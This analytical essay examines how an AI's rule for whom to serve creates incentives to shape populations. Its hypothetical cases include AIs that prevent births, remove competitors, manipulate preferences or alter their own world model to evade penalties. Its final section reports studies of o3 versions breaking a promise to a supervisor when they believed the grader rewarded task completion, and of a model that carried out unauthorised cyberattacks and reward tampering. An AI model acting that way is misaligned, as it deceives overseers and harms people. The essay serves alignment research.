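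Quotas and bonds avoid this difficulty because they limit how many minds people create rather than how much each one counts. They could also apply to an AI that creates workers between re-sets, but someone independent of the AI would have to enforce them.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind could review later changes to it and veto them after seeing the effects. Designers could adapt this by giving newcomers a trial period before their places became permanent. The trial might expose an attempt to fill the list with supporters, but it would also give existing members another chance to exclude people.

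Some people may even want the AI to create loyal newcomers. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that a large majority of contented digital minds, motivated to uphold an agreed settlement, could protect a human minority. It also asks whether it is objectionable to engineer minds to consent in this way. The same method could protect a fair settlement or entrench an unfair one, so it matters a great deal whether the AI or a wider public chooses it.

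### Generations that overrule one another

Human generations face a similar conflict. The economist Partha Dasgupta has defended generation-relative utilitarianism, under which people already alive may give less weight to people who might exist than to themselves. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), he argued that potential people, unlike people who will in fact exist, cannot be parties to a contract. He found that a generation-relative ethics can recommend a considerably smaller population than classical utilitarianism, which maximises total welfare.

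Dasgupta returned to the subject in *Birth and Death* with models of one generation, two generations and an endless series of generations. Maskin describes the two-generation model in *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death*. In this model, the people already alive choose how many newcomers to add, and they give the newcomers' welfare a reduced weight. Everyone then gets an equal share of what the economy produces. The first generation therefore has to plan for equal sharing with people whose welfare it does not yet weigh fully.

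The food example shows how this can lead generations to disagree. Suppose 60 units remain for the second period and the residents give each possible child a weight of 0.4. Without the children, the second period is worth 24.49 to the residents. With the children, it is worth 22.36 for the residents plus 1.79 for the children, a total of 24.15, so the residents prefer not to have them. If the children are born anyway and count in full, the same outcome is worth 26.83. The residents would have children only if they gave each child a weight above about 0.48.

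In its summary of a lecture by Dasgupta, the economics research institute INET Oxford acknowledges that giving existing people special weight raises the "spectre of intransitivity", meaning a theory that does so might rank A above B and B above C but not A above C.

Maskin agrees with Dasgupta that the present generation should not try to choose population sizes beyond the next one. Both treat these choices as a game between generations. Dasgupta proposes a Nash equilibrium, in which each generation makes its best choice taking the others' choices as given. Maskin prefers a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each generation also considers how later ones would respond if it chose differently. Maskin's approach is more realistic about people, but an AI that reasons this way spends 65.5 units early and gains by blocking the children.

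Designers could instead try to make the successive lists agree. The economist John Quiggin (2008) shows how much this would require in *Equity between overlapping generations*. He proves that if we count everyone alive at any given moment equally, the only consistent ranking of outcomes counts all people equally, whenever they are born. The proof assumes the standard conditions of transitivity, independence and Pareto optimality. Pareto optimality here means that a change that helps someone and harms nobody is an improvement.

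Overlapping lives link the generations. A woman counts the same as her daughter because they are alive together, and the daughter counts the same as her own grandchild for the same reason. The woman and her great-grandchild must therefore count equally, even if they never meet.

In a blog post about the result, *“Future generations” are already here* (2012), Quiggin considers a policy that discounts future welfare by 3% a year. With 25 years between generations, the lifetime welfare of people over 50 gets about twice the weight of their children's and four times the weight of their grandchildren's, although all three generations may be alive at once. A re-set rule has a similar effect. In the second period of the food example, the AI gives the children the same weight as the residents, but its plan in the first period gave them none. To be consistent, it would have to count all twelve from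 the start, as in the last row of the table.

Quiggin's result concerns how much weight people get. Consistency is more demanding when the AI's choices also affect who exists. Hammond (1988) studied rules that judge options by their consequences and never lead to later regret, in cases where the consequences include population size. He found that, given a few further conditions, such as the irrelevance of distant ancestors, these rules amount to classical utilitarianism. In the small community, that would mean choosing ADD.

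Hammond thinks the best way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to recognise that potential parents have legitimate interests in the size of their families. Those interests could weigh against a plan that pressed people to have more children than they want, but they would do less to stop an AI that manufactures newcomers without parents.

### When the counterfactual rule escapes the conflict

A counterfactual rule can be as consistent as a permanent list without leaving out everyone born later. Suppose the designers fix the baseline once, as the world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. If both children would be born in that world, they are on the list from the first day. The AI spends 54.5 units now, saves 65.5, and has no reason to change its plan when the children arrive. It also has no reason to try to block their enrolment, since they are already on the list.

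The AI may be unsure who would have existed, and its estimate will change as it learns, but its objective stays the same. If the baseline is equally likely to contain both children or neither, the AI spends about 57.2 units now and divides the rest when it finds out which is true. It planned for both answers from the beginning, so it has no reason to avoid the evidence.

The conflict returns if the baseline restarts at each step, so that "without the AI" means "if the AI stopped acting now". Suppose the AI has carried out ADD. If it stopped today, the 90 newcomers would still exist and the two children would still not have been born. The new baseline therefore includes everyone the AI created and leaves out everyone whose birth it prevented. The average for ADD is then 9.5 again, as under a live rule.

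An AI with a restarting baseline would again have to foresee the changes or ignore them, with the same problems as a re-set list. Designers might still be tempted to restart the baseline, because predicting what would happen if the AI stopped today is easier than working out how a world that never had the AI would look after fifty years.

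## Whether "without the AI" picks out a definite population

Designers who fix the baseline once, on the day the AI starts, still have to say which imagined world they mean. In one, nobody builds the AI, and in another, it exists but sits idle. After fifty years, these two worlds would contain different people.

### What the AI does in the imagined world

Researchers who study side effects have compared several baselines in detail. A side effect is a change an agent makes that its task doesn't require, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. To discourage such changes, designers can subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

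reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and the baseline state)

where β sets how much side effects matter. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines in gridworlds. One of their measures of distance is how much harder it has become for the agent to reach various states of the world. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that related measures protect the agent's own options. A rule about whom to serve borrows only the baseline.

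The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline takes the dish off the belt. For a population, the starting state is the list of people alive when the AI begins, which gives a fixed-date rule. If the designers also penalised changes to the list, the AI would have a reason to prevent every birth and death.

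The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But the baseline causes problems when the agent's task is to improve on what would have happened. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

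With an inaction baseline, the AI counts children who would have been born without it, as the counterfactual rule intends. But the baseline can also create a problem similar to offsetting. Suppose a disease would kill two of the small community's ten residents without the AI, and the AI can cure them. If the AI serves only the people who would be alive at each moment in the baseline, it stops serving those two on the day they would have died. It then has no reason to keep them alive, and it gains from their deaths if their empty houses make the others slightly happier. Designers can prevent this by having the AI continue to serve everyone who has ever been alive in the baseline. Any children the two have later would still be missing from the baseline, so an AI that ended malaria would not count the later children of the people it saved.

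The *stepwise-inaction* baseline is the world if the agent had acted as it did until a moment ago and then done nothing. Each change the agent makes becomes part of the baseline one step later, so the agent has no reason to undo it. This also means the baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is already falling by the next step, so the baseline then includes the vase breaking.

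Researchers try to catch slow effects by simulating where each action would lead if the agent did nothing afterwards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a case where this fails. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. Their 2018 paper had favoured the stepwise baseline, but the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start.

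Births are also slow effects, so a baseline that keeps restarting leaves out the children whose births the AI has already prevented. Some later work still uses this stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) does so because the baseline penalises each action only once and never penalises doing nothing. Those are good reasons for using it to set a penalty, but they matter much less for defining whom the AI serves.

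Doing nothing can also be dangerous. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an AI driving a car on a highway, where inaction probably means a crash. Likewise, if an AI that ran a city's hospitals and water supply stopped, many people would die. If the baseline is a world where the AI stops now, the people who depend on it most are missing from the list of people it serves.

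Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, instead use a world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the AI on. They imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, and their baseline is whatever would probably follow if the signal were blocked. Using a random fault helps because if the AI were absent for some larger reason, such as a war, that would also affect who is in the baseline. But Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people whose machine failed to start would probably just try again, which would soon bring the AI into the baseline world.

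If the AI exists in the baseline but never acts, the designers don't have to guess what its builders would have done instead. But Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. Couples might put off having children because they expect the AI to start work soon. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is active.

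The designers could also specify a safe policy, such as running the hospitals exactly as human managers used to. This avoids the crash, but the designers' choice of policy then affects who is born.

| Baseline | Which later births count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | None | The list empties as people die |
| Nobody starts the AI | Those that would happen in its absence | Its builders may try again, or others may build something similar |
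| The AI exists but never acts | Those that would happen if it sat idle | People react to its presence |
| The AI stops acting now | Those still to come after everything it has done | Past population shaping carries over, and people who depend on the AI drop out |
| The AI follows a safe policy | Those that would happen under that policy | The designers' choice of policy affects who is born |

None of these is obviously the correct meaning of "without the AI". In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of baseline policy to future work. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines an AI's influence on people's preferences by comparison with a do-nothing policy, but acknowledges that such a policy is hard to specify in practice.

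### Different children in every world

Even if the designers settle on one of these worlds, almost everyone born there after the first year would be a different person from anyone born in the actual world.

Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm. If our parents had conceived a month later, the egg would have been different, and even a short delay would probably have meant a different sperm. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that an act as small as lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds. A child with different genes is then born and goes on to change much else.

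Parfit called the resulting puzzle the non-identity problem. In his example, a community can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. Using them up makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse after that. But the choice affects whom people meet and when they have children, so nobody alive in the bad centuries would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, using up the resources has not made any of them worse off, yet most of us think there is something wrong with it.

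The same reasoning undermines a counterfactual rule that counts specific individuals. Suppose the parents in the small community have not yet conceived the two children. Whatever the AI does will slightly change the parents' days, so they will have two children under HELP and two under NEGLECT, but never the two they would have had without the AI. The rule's list includes the children from the world without the AI, who score 0 because they are never born, and omits the children who are born.

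| How the AI counts children | HELP (residents 7, children 6) | NEGLECT (residents 7.5, children 1) |
|---|---|---|
| By name, if the same children are born in every world | 82 ÷ 12 = 6.83 | 77 ÷ 12 = 6.42 |
| By name, if different children are born | 70 ÷ 12 = 5.83 | 75 ÷ 12 = 6.25 |
| By headcount | 82 ÷ 12 = 6.83 | 77 ÷ 12 = 6.42 |

NEGLECT now wins if the AI counts by name. The two zeros lower both averages without changing their order, so the AI ranks these plans as it would under a fixed-date rule. Leaving out the missing children doesn't help, since NEGLECT then wins by 7.5 to 7. Comparing each person's life with their life in the baseline, where all twelve would score 5, doesn't help either, because NEGLECT then produces a gain of 25 points and HELP a gain of 20. Using the baseline people as judges works better, because a judge doesn't have to be born. But judges who are never born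 may care less about the strangers born in their place.

The populations with and without a global AI would diverge very quickly. Once the AI has affected most people's daily lives, the only people born later who would exist in both worlds are those already conceived. At about 130 million births a year, that is roughly 100 million children. A rule that counts specific individuals would therefore serve almost the same people as a fixed-date rule with a cutoff nine months after the AI starts.

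It could also give the AI a reason to do nothing. Lindner and colleagues warn that when the world is very sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action takes it far from the baseline, so an agent that avoids side effects may never act. They add that the problem gets worse as the agent gets better at predicting consequences. An AI that counts by name has a similar reason to do nothing if its baseline is a world where it exists but sits idle, because the baseline children are born only if it sits idle. With two children expected, inaction gives the community's twelve people a total of 60, which is less than the 70 for HELP or the 75 for NEGLECT. With six expected, inaction gives sixteen people a total of 80, so the AI would leave everyone at 5. Inaction has the highest total whenever more than five children are expected, and over a century there would be far more than that.

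### Counting heads instead of names

The natural fix is the quota reading. The AI predicts how many people each generation would contain, and whoever is born fills those places. In the example, this restores the original scores, and HELP wins.

Parfit's response to the puzzle supports this repair when the same number of people would live either way. He held that an outcome is then worse if the people in it are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. HELP and NEGLECT both lead to twelve people, so it shouldn't matter which children are born.

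Armstrong and Levinstein arrived at a similar idea because no two possible worlds match atom for atom. They suggest describing the world by millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treating two worlds as equivalent if their measurements match. For a population, the measurements could be the number of births in each region each year.

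They also want to compare only what the AI could predict in advance. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter, who votes for one candidate instead of another partly because the breakfast included apricots. That vote decides the election. The breakfast had a large effect, but they don't think it should count as a large impact, since many small events could have swung such a close election.

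Lindner and colleagues object that broad measurements solve only part of the problem, because chaotic events can affect them too. If the winner of that election pays families to have more children, the number of births changes along with the names. The AI would have to average over both election results.

An average may not match anything that could have happened. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases, and not to break the vase in the other 90%. To do this, the agent has to know which case it is in. Researchers can arrange this in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do so elsewhere.

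Births raise the same difficulty. Suppose the parents would have had two children or none, with equal probability, so the AI sets the quota at one. If they would have had none, the AI has a reason to press them for a child, because an empty place scores 0. If they would have had two, and the one place gets the average score of the two, each child has half the weight they should. HELP then totals 70 + 6 = 76 and NEGLECT totals 75 + 1 = 76, so the AI is indifferent between them.

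In a large population, many of these errors cancel out. A demographer can forecast next year's births fairly well without knowing any one couple's plans. But errors about a shared change, such as a fall in the number of children people want, do not cancel out. The United Nations' low- and high-fertility scenarios imply about 7 billion and 14 billion people in 2100. If the AI used quotas from the lower scenario when the higher one was right, people born after 2026 would get less than half the weight they should.

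Designers can bring later generations back in by specifying how many people the AI serves instead of which people, but the AI can then once again gain by creating people who are easy to please to make up that number.

### When the world without the AI goes badly

A headcount doesn't help if the baseline contains no people. Suppose an asteroid would kill everyone in 2040 unless the AI deflects it. An AI that serves everyone who would have lived up to that date has a strong reason to deflect it, because it serves the people alive in 2040. But the baseline has no births after the impact, so the AI treats every child born from then on as someone it has added. The rule becomes a fixed-date rule set at 2040, and the AI would choose NEGLECT for children born in 2041.

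Extinction doesn't have to be certain to have this effect. If the AI adds scores by headcount, and there is a probability *p* that humanity would have survived long enough for the two children to be born, the expected totals are

HELP: 70 + 12*p*

NEGLECT: 75 + 2*p*

HELP wins only if *p* is above one half. The more dangerous the world would have been without the AI, the less weight the AI gives to people born after it removes the danger.

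A bad baseline matters less in side-effects research. Krakovna and colleagues use the baseline to filter out harms that the agent didn't cause, and the filter can work even if the default outcome is terrible. Armstrong and Levinstein do need a workaround for deflecting an asteroid, because that is a very large impact and a low-impact AI would refuse to do it. They propose using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for aiming a laser and acts as if the other were switched off. Neither expects its own answer to change anything, but together their answers aim the laser at the asteroid. This method would save the people alive at the time without adding anyone born later to a list of people the AI serves.

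Designers could leave extinction out of the baseline, for instance by using an ordinary population forecast. This seems the best answer, but the baseline then includes a moral decision that people born after a narrowly avoided extinction should count, and it is no longer a prediction of what would happen without the AI.

A rival's AI may cause the opposite problem by adding far too many people to the baseline. If one group of designers had not built its AI, another might have built a powerful AI that carried out ADD. The baseline would then contain the ten residents and 90 easily pleased newcomers, but not the two children. Counting by name, HELP scores 70 ÷ 100 = 0.7 and ADD scores 9.5. The AI would therefore create the newcomers, even though the rule was meant to remove its reason for doing so. Non-identity might not prevent this, because an AI that could work out the design of a software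 mind could reproduce it exactly. Counting heads doesn't solve the problem either, since HELP would fill only two of the 90 extra places and score 0.82.

If several AIs follow the counterfactual rule, each may also ignore harm that they cause together. Suppose two AIs each pollute the community's water enough to prevent the births. If either AI had been absent, the other would still have prevented them, so the children are missing from both baselines and neither AI counts them. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a related risk that a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the others, but they call this a patch and say it doesn't rule out further problems.

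The designers could take every powerful AI out of the baseline. They would then have to say what kept people from building one for a century. Any of a treaty, an economic collapse or a shortage of computer chips would stop them, but these would lead to very different populations.

Designers who remove influences other than their own AI's also have to decide where to stop. Baum suggests that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, they might be a large majority in the Americas, with smaller communities elsewhere. Because Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations, he thinks an AI built to follow society's values might then do the same. A baseline that removes only the AI leaves the effects of the genocide in place.

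If designers removed the genocide as well, the non-identity problem would be extreme, because after five centuries of different meetings and marriages, a list of names would include hardly anyone now alive, Indigenous or not. The designers would have to correct the groups' shares instead. For example, if two of ten residents belong to a group that would have made up half the community, the AI could give those two a weight of 2.5 each and the other eight a weight of 0.625 each. This makes some sense for an AI that combines people's values, the kind Baum discusses. In an AI that counts welfare, it would make one resident's pain matter four times as much as another's.

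The size of the correction depends on which events the designers imagine never happened. Because imported diseases also killed many people, a world without the killings would have a different population from a world without the migration. There were also many earlier conquests, and the further back the designers go, the less anyone knows about the numbers.

Designers could limit corrections to wrongs against communities that still exist and can make a claim. That limit is a principle of justice, which they could not derive from the idea of a world without the AI. If they want to correct for past killings, they would do better to set the weights openly than to hide them in a prediction.

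### What anyone could learn about the baseline

Everitt and colleagues' condition for learning about an imagined world is that stable causes work the same way there as in the actual world. Births plausibly meet this condition at first. On the day after the AI starts, people in both worlds decide whether to have children for the same reasons, and data from before that day apply to both.

Forty years later, the AI may have transformed medicine, work, housing and what people expect from family life. All recent evidence about why people have children would then come from a world the AI has changed. To estimate how many children people would have had without it, the AI would have to rely on habits recorded decades earlier and guess how they would have changed. Errors also compound, because the children of one generation are the parents of the next. If the AI underestimates family size by 10% in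 each generation, its estimate for the third generation is 27% too low.

Later observations can't settle the question, because the baseline world never happens. Some still help. A volcanic eruption, for example, would probably have happened either way, so a twin network can carry information about it from the actual world to the baseline world. But counting 9 billion people in 2060 doesn't show how many there would have been without the AI.

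When a population is simulated, researchers can observe it without the influence they are studying. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) studied how rival campaigns change opinions in groups of language-model agents, and ran the same population 20 times with no campaign. Average opinion still drifted, and the agents' opinions became more alike on every topic. On one topic, MMR, the drift accounted for about two fifths of the total change seen when campaigns competed, so anyone who compared the end of a run with its beginning would have credited the campaigns with too much. The starting state can therefore be a poor stand-in for a world without influence. Measuring the drift required rerunning the population, which nobody can do with humanity.

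A region that went without the AI would be a partial substitute for a world without it. Its birth rate might help estimate the baseline for the first few years. But the region would still trade and exchange migrants with the rest of the world, and its people might reasonably object to missing out on new medicines for the sake of a comparison.

An estimate that nobody can check is also easy to abuse. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that their AI calculates its penalty with its own model of the world, so a change to the model could change the penalty. Naiff and Goel have to assume that the agent doesn't cheat in this way. In the small community, the AI could raise its score for NEGLECT from 6.42 to 7.5 by adopting a model in which the parents would never have had children, and nobody could use birth records to prove that model wrong.

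Designers could prevent this by having demographers publish a table of expected births before the AI starts and defining the baseline as that table. The table might be wrong by billions of people in 2100, and it would not identify any individual. But the AI could not change the figures, and outsiders could check whether the AI was using them.

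## Which incentives to shape the population remain

A published table of births would stop the AI from rewriting the list of people it serves, but the AI still wouldn't be indifferent to who is alive, because people off the list affect people on it. No formal result covers this case exactly, and the closest results concern an AI that can change what people want.

### When people's wishes change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models a person who can be in several mental states and who scores the AI's actions differently in each. The AI can move the person from one state to another, so its designers must choose which state's scores to use.

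In one example, an AI chooses at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially gives it 10 points for leaving him alone and −100 for showing him the theories. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he then gives 100 points for more theories and −100 for being left alone. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories every time totals 100 points over three steps (−100, then 100 twice), while leaving him alone totals 30.

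The other example adapts one of Parfit's cases. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he won't pursue it unless the AI encourages him. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and score it −10 at every step.

The paper compares eight objectives. The last two columns of the table show what the best plan does when Bob is not yet a believer and Derek is not yet a poet.

| Objective | Whose scores the AI uses | Bob | Derek |
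|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each moment without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
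| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI must not alter how the person's wishes develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Leaves him alone | Encourages him |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, which the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, none of whom may prefer that the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

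Initial reward resembles a fixed-date rule, and natural-shifts reward resembles a counterfactual rule. Both protect Bob, but both lead the AI to make Derek a poet and keep him one, because neither counts his unhappiness as a poet. Initial reward scores the outcome by what Derek wanted at the start, while natural-shifts reward uses what he would have wanted without the AI. Without the AI, he would never have tried poetry and would still long for it.

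Under initial reward, the AI's behavior also depends on what the person wants at the start. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, the AI keeps him believing, and if he happens to lose interest, it converts him again. Retraining the AI on Bob's latest wishes might not help, because by then he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Under constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, the AI avoids both mistakes by doing nothing. It also does nothing for Diana, who is tired. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, and once she was energetic, she would be glad of the nudges. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only their numbers can't do both, because the numbers are exactly the same.

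These cases are invented, and the paper assumes that the AI already knows how each person's wishes would change. The cases prove that each of the objectives can fail, but they don't show how often that would happen.

### From wishes to populations

Derek's case carries over to populations. Suppose the small community's ten residents wish their town were livelier. On the reference date, they would rate a town with 200 newcomers at 9 and their quiet town at 6. Once they lived among the newcomers, they would hate the noise and rate the town at 3. An AI that uses their ratings from the reference date brings in the newcomers and keeps them there. So does an AI that uses the ratings the residents would have given in a world without the AI, because there the town stays quiet and they still wish it were livelier. Under both rules, the AI increases the population from 10 to 210 even though it gives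 the newcomers' ratings no weight.

An AI that counted the residents' satisfaction as they experienced it would take the 3 into account and leave the town quiet. It would also have the same incentive as Bob's AI to change what the residents like.

The analogy is weaker for people who are never born. Derek the poet exists and can say he is unhappy, so anyone who checks his real-time scores can see that something has gone wrong. If an AI prevents the births of two children, everyone who exists afterwards may be content.

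This matters most for ParetoUD, which gives each version of a person a veto and, for a population, might give each person one. Suppose everyone would score 5 without the AI, and HELP gives the residents 7 and the children 6. HELP would pass if the same children were born either way, but almost anything the AI does changes which children the parents conceive. If a child who is never born scores 0 and has a veto, both of the children who would have been born without the AI object to HELP, and only inaction passes. If such children have no veto, the AI could raise the residents to 7.5 by preventing the births, and nobody with a veto would object.

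Constrained real-time reward works slightly better, because it compares probabilities instead of single histories. Which sperm reaches the egg is already random, and an AI that only caused a different one to reach it would leave the probabilities unchanged. But curing infertility, building cheap housing or opening a university would all change the probabilities of particular births, so a strict version of the constraint would forbid them.

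### Harm without a motive

Removing an AI's motive to change a delicate part of the world doesn't prevent the AI from changing it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues' method for protecting delicate parts therefore also requires them to be *stable*, meaning that actions with some other purpose are unlikely to damage them. They compare a part that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box that comes apart easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet.

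Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article, in which readers became more interested in whatever they saw. They ran each version 100 times for 2,000 steps. Readers' preferences drifted even when the service chose articles at random. Accurate recommenders made the drift worse because they showed a reader the same topic again and again. The researchers' remedy, which moves recommenders between groups of readers, slowed the drift at first. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift then overtook that of the ordinary system.

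Farquhar and colleagues point out that stability is hard to prove, though a single counterexample can disprove it. They think assuming stability may be reasonable for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The assumption seems less reasonable for birth rates, because they respond to housing, wages, schooling and medicine, and a powerful AI would be working on all of these.

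Suppose a new way of treating the community's water would raise each resident from 7 to 7.01 but prevent one of the two births. A fixed-date AI would adopt it for the extra 0.1 points. Preventing the birth is only a side effect, since the AI would adopt the treatment even if it had no effect on births, but the child is still never born. Under the roster and quota readings of the counterfactual rule, the loss of that child lowers the AI's score by 6 points, so it rejects the treatment. Those readings don't give this protection to people outside the baseline, such as the later children of someone whose life the AI saved.

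An AI with a motive to shape the population is usually more dangerous than one that changes it by accident, because it searches for whatever works. But the size of an accidental change depends on how much the AI does. A small firm that ignores its effect on birth rates will hardly alter them, but an AI that runs a country's housing and hospitals could halve them without noticing.

### Reasons to want more people, or fewer

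Under a fixed-date rule, the value to the AI of one more later-born person is

help they give to people on the list − what they cost people on the list

Suppose raising a child takes 3 points from the listed people, and the child's work later gives them 5. The AI then gains 2 points from the birth, so it might press parents to have more children and then give those children only what they need to keep working. If machines could do most of the work, the child might give back only 1 point, and the AI would gain 2 by preventing the birth.

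An AI would weigh people's value as workers against the competition they pose, so whether it has a motive to create people or to remove them depends on how useful their labour is. A more capable AI would need human workers less, which would give it less reason to create them and more reason to remove people as competitors.

The incentive to neglect people who are not on the list could be large. By the earlier estimate, about 4.0 billion of the 10.2 billion people alive in 2075 would be on a list from 2026. If machines grew all the food and the AI gave it only to people on the list, each of them would get about 2.5 times as much as if everyone shared it equally. With the square-root scale from the food example, their satisfaction would rise by about 60%. Many listed people would be horrified, which the AI's objective would reflect if it counted their preferences but not if it counted only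 how well they ate.

The counterfactual rule gives the AI less incentive to remove a competitor. Under the roster reading, with scores added up, a baseline child who would score 6 adds those 6 points to the total, on top of any effect on other people's scores. If the child lowers other people's scores by a net 2 points, the birth still raises the total by 4, so the AI has an incentive to favor it.

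Large enough gains for others can still outweigh the loss, as with the earlier deaths among the residents. If a dam would give a million people 0.001 points each but drown a village of 100 people who score 6 each, the AI would gain 1,000 points and lose 600. It would therefore approve the dam under either safeguard, even though everyone involved counts.

### Changing the people who count

Neither rule stops the AI from making the people it serves easier to please. Designers can respond by freezing people's values, as Hibbard does, or by using the values people would have had without the AI. Derek's case shows how each can go wrong.

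An AI could also shape the population indirectly, by changing people's minds. If it gains from fewer births, it could persuade the residents that they don't want children. A law against preventing births by force would not apply, and the residents might even be grateful for the advice.

Designers could try to block slow schemes like this by having the AI plan only a short way ahead. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* finds that this works for some kinds of influence and backfires for others. Converting Bob brings reward only from the third step, so an AI that plans two steps ahead leaves him alone. But a recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait, because it doesn't account for readers' later loss of trust. Both kinds of case arise with populations. Raising a workforce takes about twenty years, so an AI that plans one year ahead has no reason to begin.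 But getting rid of a neighbour who occupies a good house brings a benefit at once, so the same AI would still have a reason to do it.

### Cutting the second chain

Farquhar and colleagues' method could also cut the chain that both safeguards leave in place, which gives the AI incentives to use workers and remove competitors. Their ice-cream agent plans as if the person were still on the path. Similarly, a population-serving AI could evaluate every plan as if the baseline population were living in the world, regardless of who was actually there.

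In the earlier example where 90 newcomers work for the residents, the AI predicts the result as if no newcomers existed to do the work, so the residents stay at 5 and the plan gains nothing. In the example where the AI considers preventing two births to save food, it predicts the result as if the two children were there and eating, so saving food is no longer a reason to prevent the births.

If the AI evaluates every plan as though the same people would be alive regardless, it also loses the motive to save lives, because a cure for a fatal disease gets no credit for the deaths it prevents. This seems too great a loss. A compromise would treat births as fixed but count the AI's real effect on deaths. The AI would then have a reason to cure the disease and none to interfere with births, but it could still gain by killing competitors, so the designers would have to forbid that directly.

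The AI would also be planning for the wrong world. If the residents had twenty children instead of two, it would build a school for two. The ice-cream agent partly avoids this problem because it starts each decision from the current facts. Farquhar and colleagues gave one version a 10% chance of moving at random at each step. Sometimes it accidentally pushed the person into the river, then took the short way for the full 10 points. Such an AI would build the larger school once the twenty children existed. It would also move the residents into the houses of people its mistakes had killed, and it would have had no particular reason to avoid those mistakes.

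### Whether a trained model would follow the rule

Everything so far assumes that the AI maximises the objective its designers wrote. But developers train modern language models by rewarding good behaviour, not by installing an objective, and the model may learn something else that earned the same reward.

A rule about whom to serve is especially easy to learn wrongly. If the same people are present throughout every training task, a live rule, a fixed-date rule and a counterfactual rule all give the same scores, so training doesn't favour any of them. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trait that was not part of the reward function became more common when it went along with high reward, but it could not change if no available action displayed it. To teach a model to ignore the benefits of population shaping, designers would have to include tasks in which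 it could shape a population. Even then, a model rewarded under a fixed-date rule might learn a general disregard for children, because disregarding them often goes along with a high score.

The model might also learn to care about the grader, the automated process that scores its answers in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could complete the task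 only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on its estimate of the grader's preferences. In separate tests of coding style, the models followed the grader's preferences more often as training went on, but their choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. Højmark and colleagues studied a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

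A model like the late version would serve the people on a fixed list as long as it believed the grader used that list. If it came to believe the grader counted whoever was alive, it would have every incentive a live rule creates, even if the designers had specified a fixed list.

Later work suggests that the problem has limits. In August 2026, *training a misaligned reward seeker* described a large Claude model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained on 80 exploitable environments. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tampered with its reward in simulated tests, but the researchers found no sign that it sought reward beyond the current task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* adds that the model still refused to help ordinary users do harm, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. A model that wants reward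 only within a task lasting a few hours would have little reason to encourage births, which take nine months, but it could still remove names from a register in seconds.

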